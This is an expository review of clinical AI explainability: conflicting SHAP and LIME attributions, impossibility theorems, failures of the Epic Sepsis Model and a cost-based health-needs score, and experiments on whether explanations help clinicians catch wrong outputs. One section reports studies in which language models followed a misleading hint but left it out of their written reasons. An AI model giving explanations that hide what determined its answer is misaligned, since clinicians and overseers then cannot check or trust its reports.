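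A further test can help more, but it won't settle the question the way a traced route does. Suppose 40 of 135 alerts are for patients with sepsis, and a blood test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without. It will be positive for 32 patients with sepsis and 19 without, so a positive result raises the chance of sepsis from 30% to 63%. Eight of the 84 patients with negative results will also have sepsis, so a negative result lowers the chance only to about 10%. The result will change the odds less if the test measures something the model has already taken into account.

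None of these checks helps patients whose scores are too low to set off an alert. Checking the AI's route through a maze has a similar gap. If the line runs through a wall, the operator can tell that the route is wrong, but not whether there is another way out.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a risk-prediction system they had built, with 16 clinicians who treated kidney disease or assessed the risk of premature birth. AICare showed how a patient's risk had changed over successive visits, and clinicians could select an influential input to see its history. Senior clinicians used these features more actively to challenge its predictions, and tended to take slightly longer. Overall, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same.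 With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason for caution, because clinicians can feel they have confirmed a prediction when they have only checked that it fits the patient's history.

For a prediction about the distant future, the operator can do little except correct the inputs and ask whether the patient is unusual in a way the model doesn't account for. She then has to rely on how well the model has performed for similar patients.

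## When knowing the inputs does not reveal the fault

An operator who can't check a prediction directly can miss a fault even if she has a list of the main inputs. The list may give a wrong or partial picture of the model. It may also describe the model accurately while the fault lies elsewhere, such as in the target outcome or in a fact that nobody recorded.

### Two methods, two lists

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Conflicts arise partly because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares a patient with the average patient. LIME, another common method, uses near neighbours, which it creates by slightly altering the patient's data many times. It runs the model on each altered version and fits a simple weighted formula to the results.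 The explanation lists the weights in that formula.

Suppose a sepsis score includes up to 30 points for blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and any level above 4 gets the full 30. The score also includes one point for each heartbeat per minute above 90. A typical patient gets no points for either. A man with a lactate of 6 and a pulse of 100 gets 30 points for lactate and 10 for pulse, so a comparison with the typical patient ranks lactate first. But his score would be the same if his lactate were 5.5 or 6.5, so a method that measures only the effect of small changes assigns no importance to lactate and ranks pulse first.

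Both lists are correct. The first explains why his score is higher than a typical patient's, and the second shows which small changes would raise or lower it now. A nurse who sees only the heading "top reasons" can't tell which kind of list it is.

LIME's altered patients are partly random, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that small changes in the sampling can produce a different explanation for the same patient. They also say that LIME's weights, unlike SHAP's shares, do not sum to the gap between the patient's score and the baseline, so it is hard to tell whether anything is missing.

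*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) measured how often two explanation methods list the same top inputs. One method was SHAP, and the other traces a neural network's output back through its layers. The first test used Australian hospital records to predict which adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. Among patients whose deterioration the models had correctly predicted, the methods gave the same top input for 84%, the same top two for only 20%, and the same top three for under 3%. For a model that predicted which children would return to hospital within 30 days, the methods agreed on the top input 55% of the time and on the top two less than 1%.

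These figures probably overstate how much the two explanation methods disagree, because the comparison also covered two types of model. Some disagreements would also make no difference to a nurse, who will check the same thing whether the list has oxygen saturation or the lowest recent oxygen saturation. Still, alerts often show three or more reasons, and the second and third seem to depend heavily on choices the nurse knows nothing about.

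### Critical care staff who saw the conflict

Some of the same researchers then interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about such conflicts (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). Each reviewed the cases of two patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted, with three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but the other method's list omitted it. For the second, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

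The conflict did not trouble most of the clinicians. They treated an alert as a reason to examine the patient, and they cared more about whether the prediction was right than whether the explanation was. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, because the staff were responsible for working out what was wrong. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, but also worried that a factor that seemed out of context could leave a clinician less certain than before.

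That attitude is sensible when the alert is right and somebody has time to examine the patient. The interviews can't show whether it is safe when the alert is wrong, because the researchers chose only correct predictions. A clinician who is willing to overlook an odd explanation for a true alert might overlook the same warning sign for a false one. In ordinary use, clinicians also wouldn't see the conflict, since a hospital normally buys one tool with one explanation method.

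### What a share cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only an input's share of the score can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that input. In the simplest case, the model has one input, the patient's pulse. SHAP gives the pulse the whole gap between the patient's score and the average score, so if his score is 38 and the average is 20, the pulse gets 18 points. It would get the same 18 points whether a slightly faster pulse would raise his score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

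Their main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising and falling, there are always two models, one for each response, in which the input has exactly the same share. Anyone who uses only the share to tell them apart therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. In diagnostic testing terms, sensitivity and specificity cannot be guaranteed to add up to more than 100%, the total for a coin toss.

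The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The shares add up to the gap between the output and the baseline, and if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, each share depends only on that input's curve. SHAP meets both conditions.
- The comparison group includes some values outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The developer has chosen a type of model flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but models that give each input a fixed weight are not.

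Because of the third assumption, the result shows only that a share can mislead for some model of the chosen type, which may not be the model a hospital has bought. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on real data. When they used SHAP to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, they did little better than guessing. LIME and similar local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

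The three models in an earlier example showed the same problem on a small scale, since they had the same two shares but different rules. Even if pulse has a large share in the score of the man with the painful hip, his score may not fall as his pulse slows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

### Inputs that move together

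A different difficulty arises when two inputs carry almost the same information. Suppose a patient's upper blood pressure reading and average blood pressure always rise and fall together, and low pressure adds 40 points to a score. A developer who trains the model three times might get one version that takes all 40 points from the upper reading, one that takes all 40 from the average, and one that takes 20 from each. All three versions give every patient the same score, but they produce different lists of how much each input contributed.

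Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can avoid this. A ranking that is faithful to each version of the model has to change when the developer retrains it, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one version. The only alternative is to leave the two inputs tied. In their example of a lending model, income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related, and over 20 rounds of retraining each can come first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem concerns rankings across all patients, but the blood pressure example shows how the same thing can happen to one patient's list.

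Other studies have also found that explanations vary between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the top three inputs, and in 8% they shared none of the three. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that read heart tracings, found that retraining a network from a different random start changed its heat maps considerably. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match.

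Other changes do less damage. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP lists change when numerical inputs are given as broad bands rather than exact values. In one condition, about 5% of the total credit shifted, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the list, but the top never changed.

When two versions of a model rank their inputs differently, the effect on the operator depends on which inputs swap places. If two blood pressure readings swap, a nurse would check the patient's blood pressure either way. If age and kidney function swap, she would have a reason to get a blood test when kidney function ranks first, but nothing to act on when age does. The risk is greatest after an update, when she may take a new top reason as a sign that the patient has changed.

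Related inputs can also mislead her when the shares are accurate. Suppose thermometers read slightly high in warm rooms, and a model uses room temperature to correct for it. Room temperature has nothing to do with sepsis, but it gets a share of the credit because the correction depends on it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods consistently give credit to suppressors. A nurse who saw room temperature on the list might reasonably conclude that the model was broken, when it was correcting the thermometer's error.

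### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

Large language models can explain their answers in fluent sentences that are easier to follow than a chart of shares, but these explanations often leave out what determined the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models from 2025 100 medical exam questions, with a hint naming a wrong answer. The models chose the wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a similar pattern in 12 openly available models on general knowledge and science questions. Of 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, only about a third mentioned it in the part the user would normally read, although most of the models'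 working notes did. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, instead removed stated reasons from the question to see whether the answer changed. In six mostly small models, only 23.3% of the medical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed. That figure is harder to interpret because several of a patient's findings may point to the same diagnosis, so removing one might change nothing even if the model had used them all. The hint tests are better evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could see that the explanation left it out.

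### A heat map that exposed a fault

Attributions do sometimes reveal a serious fault. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined neural networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did extremely well on images from the same sources as their training data but much worse on images from elsewhere. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that radiographers place at the edge of an X-ray to show left and right, as well as arrows and other annotations.

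The X-rays of patients with and without Covid-19 came from different collections, and each collection had its own style of marker. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. The researchers tested this by swapping markers between images, which changed the networks' outputs.

A doctor would have had a good chance of noticing this fault without understanding neural networks, because a letter in the corner of an X-ray can't be a sign of lung disease. The heat map worked because the fault lay in what the networks used, and what they used was obviously irrelevant. If they had relied on patients' positioning, which also differs between hospitals, a highlighted shoulder might have been easier to explain away.

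### A score that predicted the wrong thing

An operator cannot detect a fault in the target outcome from the list of inputs. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of its scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for the programme. It also asked family doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th percentile, and gave the doctors some background information about each patient.

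At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and the health system treated that as a measure of how much care the patient would need. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm learned this pattern accurately.

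An accurate list of inputs would have shown a doctor past diagnoses, medications and costs, which all seem like sensible grounds for scoring medical need. A performance record might not have revealed the problem either, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. As with the model that rated asthma patients as low risk, the danger came from using a correct prediction for the wrong purpose.

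The most useful thing for a doctor to know would have been that the score predicted spending. She could then have asked whether her patient had been going without care, and recommended him despite a low score. She still could not have measured the disparity from her own patients, because that required health and cost records for tens of thousands of people. The health system had those records and could have compared them. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, they reduced the disparity by 84%.

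### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a different fault, one that a reader could have suspected from a list of its inputs. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Emily Barey of Epic said in an interview with Healthcare IT News (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that the model's 50 inputs included laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders.

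In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the hospital's alert level, a score of 6 or more, the model caught only a third of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of the alerts were right. An alert is supposed to help patients whose doctors have not given timely antibiotics, but only 7% of the patients with sepsis were in that group and flagged by the model.

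Medication orders were probably part of the trouble. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders blood tests and antibiotics before the patient meets the formal definition. If the model counts the antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, its score rises because the doctor has already recognised the problem. In a later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians had recognised it. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays and found that in 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered relevant tests or treatment before the patient met the definition.

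| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order for relevant tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The drop was largest when the test stopped at the first order for blood cultures, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect infection.

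Only part of the drop is evidence that the model was copying clinicians, because less is known about a patient early in a stay, which makes the task harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model that used no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall for Epic's model suggests that it did depend on clinicians' decisions, but most of the fall between the last two rows of the table might have happened anyway.

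*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alerts caught about 15% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A nurse who saw an antibiotic order near the top of the list of inputs could have realized that the score partly repeated the doctor's opinion. The triage level in the Mayo Clinic model could serve as a similar warning. But she could not have worked out from the list how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases, because that requires comparing the times of thousands of scores and orders.

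### Nine hospitals and one trial

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Tuttle and colleagues report that published AUCs for this version range from 0.47 to 0.83, although part of that spread arises because researchers differed in which scores they counted. An individual alert would have looked the same whether the model worked well or badly at that hospital.

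But the same model may have helped patients in at least one emergency department. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned patients to standard sepsis care or to care in which staff also saw the model's warning. According to Barey, patients in the second group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, spent less time in hospital and lived longer, and MetroHealth ended the trial early so that staff could see the warning for every emergency patient.

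Barey works for the company that sells the model, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits. Even so, a randomised trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any of the accuracy studies, because it compares patient outcomes. The two kinds of result are also compatible. MetroHealth had a team of doctors and pharmacists ready to respond to the warnings, so an alert that told a doctor nothing new could still have brought the drugs sooner. The trial tested the model and the team together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Kamran and colleagues mention another study of the model in which antibiotics were given no sooner.

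### The current version

Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the stays flagged by the new version involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

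The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians having acted first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran it at nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC fell more in their study, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they left out scores from after the first lactate order, but it was still well above chance.

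All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The alerts were also live, so some may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate than it was. The hospitals' sepsis rates did not rise after the change, so this effect was probably small.

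False alarms are still common. Over a 12-hour period, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who was about to develop sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a nurse who moves between hospitals may see two alerts with the same name but very different track records.

### Facts outside the record

Sometimes only the operator can know what is wrong with a score. If the wife of the man with the painful hip mentions his confusion and nobody enters it, nothing on the screen will show that the remark is missing. One of the doctors Rahman and colleagues interviewed said that "so many variables outside of obs" (routine observations) guided decisions.

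The clinicians in that study wanted future tools to include more of this context, such as a patient's medical history and, for children, the parents' concerns. They also said that movement and medication can change vital signs. A crying child will have a fast pulse, and a list that puts the pulse first will be accurate but misleading. Unlike the nurse beside the bed, a hospital analyst who later studies the records cannot hear the crying.

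The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | What an operator would see | Fact that would expose the fault | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 X-rays | A heat map over a marker at the edge of the image | The marker has no connection with lung disease | The operator, from the heat map |
| Health-needs score | A score based on sensible medical inputs | It predicts cost, and Black patients with the same score are sicker | The operator, if told the target outcome; only the institution could measure the gap |
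| First Epic model, timing | A high score, perhaps with antibiotics listed as an input | Most of its accuracy came after clinicians had acted | The operator might suspect it; only the institution could measure it |
| First Epic model, location | The same kind of alert in every hospital | Accuracy was lower where patients were sicker | The institution |
| Unrecorded confusion or crying | An accurate list of recorded inputs | Something visible or audible at the bedside | The operator |

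An institution that can find a fault may not look for it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues add that Epic makes the full details of how it developed the model available to its customers, who are the hospitals rather than the nurses who use the scores.

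## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

A hospital can search thousands of records for a model's faults, but a clinician has to judge one output at a time. Supporters of explanations expect them to make that judgement easier. To test this, researchers usually give clinicians patient descriptions and an AI's advice, then compare those who also see an explanation with those who don't.

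Some studies measure how closely clinicians follow the AI's advice, and others ask clinicians how much they trust it. Neither measure shows whether an explanation helps clinicians catch mistakes. To test that, researchers need to know the right answer for every patient and report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Following the advice more closely

A common measure of acceptance is the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation, the AI recommends six, and she changes her order to four. She has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be the same even if the AI's recommendation was wrong.

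In a 2025 experiment by Hur and colleagues, 63 doctors decided how much blood to order before surgery. They followed an AI's advice more closely when it came with a SHAP chart than when it came alone, and most closely when a written clinical explanation accompanied the chart. This is good evidence that explanations persuade doctors, but it doesn't show that the doctors ordered the right amount of blood more often, because they would also have followed bad advice more closely if an explanation made it more convincing.

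A series of British studies used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates the chance that a patient with symptoms has an undiagnosed cancer. The first, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), tested 157 general practitioners (GPs) on 20 invented patients with possible bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw the algorithm's score and could change their answers. Their inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but they switched between referring and not referring only 3% of the time.

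The odds that GPs changed their inclination were almost three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low score didn't really influence the answer but a high one did. This is sensible if missing a cancer is much worse than making an unnecessary referral.

Half of the GPs had first read how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and that it correctly distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. These GPs ended the study with a better opinion of the algorithm, but the information had no detectable effect on their decisions. The result counts against the view that proven performance is enough, at least if a hospital hopes to change how staff use a model by telling them about its record.

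The same group later added a chart showing how much weight each input carried. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice about cancer, although a chart of inputs did lead doctors to follow advice about blood. The group suspected that GPs had found the new chart hard to understand.

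Rago and colleagues then tested whether 94 members of the public and 69 medical students understood such charts. Most could name the input with the largest share, but when asked to choose the correct meaning of a SHAP percentage from four descriptions, both groups did about as well as guessing. This question was harder than the test the nurses and doctors passed with the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

In the first QCancer study, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68% once GPs saw the score. However, the researchers defined an appropriate decision by the score itself. Referring a patient was right if QCancer put the risk at 3% or more, the threshold in national guidance, and wrong otherwise. The algorithm therefore could not be wrong, and a GP who rejected its score for a good reason would have been marked wrong, so the improvement is another measure of whether GPs accepted the score.

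GPs also disagreed for reasons unrelated to the model. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, found that 200 GPs left their referral answers unchanged 75% of the time after seeing the score. The strongest predictor of referral was how much the GP thought referrals benefited patients, and seeing the score did not significantly weaken the influence of this belief. Two GPs could agree that a patient's risk was 4% but disagree about whether to refer, and an explanation of where the 4% came from would not settle their disagreement.

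### Models with a deliberate fault

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations expose an AI model's mistakes. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model, for example, always predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

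| Shown to the clinician | Diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered about two of those points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heat maps could have prevented more than half the loss or none of it.

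The heat maps should have had a good chance of exposing the model's bias, because they could highlight areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bone when the model was relying on age. A similar clue led researchers to the fault in the Covid-19 networks described earlier, but they were looking for a fault and could compare many images. The clinicians had a patient to diagnose, and most did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

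This experiment is stronger evidence than the acceptance studies because it measured accuracy and included advice that was wrong for a known reason. However, it tested only heat maps. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output but not how they influenced it, so a written explanation such as "this patient's age raised the estimate" might have exposed the bias more clearly.

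### Averages and individuals

Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought them to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. They improved mostly by changing their answers to match the AI's, and the heat maps did not describe the tumour features that would have helped them decide when the AI was wrong.

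An average can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each looked at 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data, to indicate that the fetus looked like others of a certain age.

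Working alone, the ten clinicians were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the average error to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The table shows five of the ten clinicians.

| Change in average error with explanations | The clinician's comment on the explanations |
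|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | Seeing the area the AI used improved trust and understanding |
| 0.2 days better | The explanations were very confusing |
| 0.4 days worse | Proof that the AI was accurate would be explanation enough |
| 4.4 days worse | Lost interest in the AI and stopped looking at its estimates |
| 4.6 days worse | It was interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate |

Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved. But the researchers note that this contradicts earlier work, including a study in which doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were didn't correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. So a hospital probably can't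 tell which staff an explanation helps just by asking them.

With only ten people, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The clinicians also always saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice, so practice may account for part of the small average improvement. The task was unfamiliar too, because sonographers normally measure a fetus to work out its age, and none of the participants had trained to judge it by eye.

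The AI alone was wrong by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians as a group would have been more accurate if they had copied it every time. Jabbour's clinicians, by contrast, would have been less accurate if they had accepted the biased model's output more often. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown this difference.

Explanations did make clinicians more confident. The sonographers' confidence rose slightly at each stage, although their trust in the AI did not. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists' confidence and trust both rose significantly when they used an AI that gave text explanations and marked regions of the image, compared with an ordinary AI. Although extra confidence is useful to a clinician who is right, it may discourage one who is wrong from checking further.

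### Written explanations for patients and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations written by a large language model on 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

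The lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was, and some also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI's help.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
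|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of explanation made people more likely to be right when the AI was right and more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, and when the AI was wrong, they reduced accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma. The written explanation said that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma and sounded reasonable to someone who couldn't judge how well it applied.

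People with written explanations still had the best overall result, because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been wrong half the time and people had reacted the same way, written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by about 3.9 points, and plain predictions would have lowered it by about 3.0. A display can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors, which the average alone does not show.

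The physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the skin disease in a photograph themselves, and could offer up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in roughly four out of five cases. Physicians who saw only its prediction gained 25.8 percentage points, and those who also saw a written explanation gained 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

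When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them from bad advice. That may be partly right, as medical students, who had less experience, relied on the AI more. But doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is eczema, the AI says psoriasis, and the patient has Lyme disease. If she switches to psoriasis, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy is the same because both answers are wrong.

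The study's measure of deference has a related weakness. The study counted people as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, but these people had also been less accurate before they saw any advice. Some may have followed the AI, while others may have been unable to diagnose the difficult cases, and the measure can't distinguish between them. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that more physicians were deferential if they saw the AI's written explanation before giving their own diagnosis.

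Written explanations did help the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without any AI, even when the AI was wrong. For lay people, written explanations for wrong predictions made the match worse. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a specialist, so this benefit could matter even if her first diagnosis is no better.

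### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Another experiment from 2026 seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a medical journal, each with a short history and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

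Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a short answer. Both differences were significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to radiologists better recognizing when the AI was wrong.

The detailed figures give less support to that explanation. The ranges in the table depend on whether the AI's reasons were correct, as well as whether its diagnosis was correct.

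| Format | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave a step-by-step argument as when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step group did better mainly because it accepted a larger share of the correct diagnoses and saw more of them. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps had also changed its answers, so it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15.

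One extra correct answer in 20 could account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. If nine in ten radiologists accepted that diagnosis, and none would have found it otherwise, it would add 4.5 points to the group's accuracy. The true contribution is probably smaller because some radiologists would have got the case right anyway.

When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI and its reasons were equally good or bad in every format, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage, though they point out that this removes the cases where the format made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, the step-by-step argument still had an advantage. This is reasonable evidence that it helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

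The list of five possibilities did worst, even though alternatives might be expected to keep a doctor's mind open. Radiologists accepted the AI's first suggestion most of the time, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of named diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. The list differed somewhat from what Miller proposed when he argued for presenting evidence on both sides, because it still ranked the options by how well they fitted.

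### How far the two studies conflict

The table compares how written explanations affected the three groups. "Plain answer" means the prediction and its confidence for the first two groups and the short answer for the radiologists.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or harmless mole, from a photograph | Name a skin disease from a photograph | Name a diagnosis from scans and a short history |
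| AI was right | 83% | About 79% | 75% or 80%, depending on format |
| Gain with plain answer | 4.8 points | 25.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Gain with written explanation | 7.7 points | 17.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Difference between the two | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |

Chance could account for a good part of the disagreement between the radiologist and physician studies. The radiologist study had only 23 participants in the step-by-step group and 24 in the short-answer group. The confidence interval for the benefit of the step-by-step argument runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. For the physicians, the interval for written explanations runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. A true benefit of two or three points would fit both intervals.

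The two studies also used different plain answers. The one radiologists saw averaged 63 words and often included a few reasons, so that study mostly compared a short explanation with a long one. The one physicians saw was a diagnosis and a percentage. A brief explanation may add little to a bare prediction, and a thorough one may add something to a brief one, but neither study tested both comparisons.

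The two studies also generated their explanations differently. In the skin study, one model made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote reasons supporting it, whether or not the diagnosis was right. In the radiology study, the same model produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, so the reasoning could improve the diagnosis, though a language model's stated reasons may still leave out what determined its answer.

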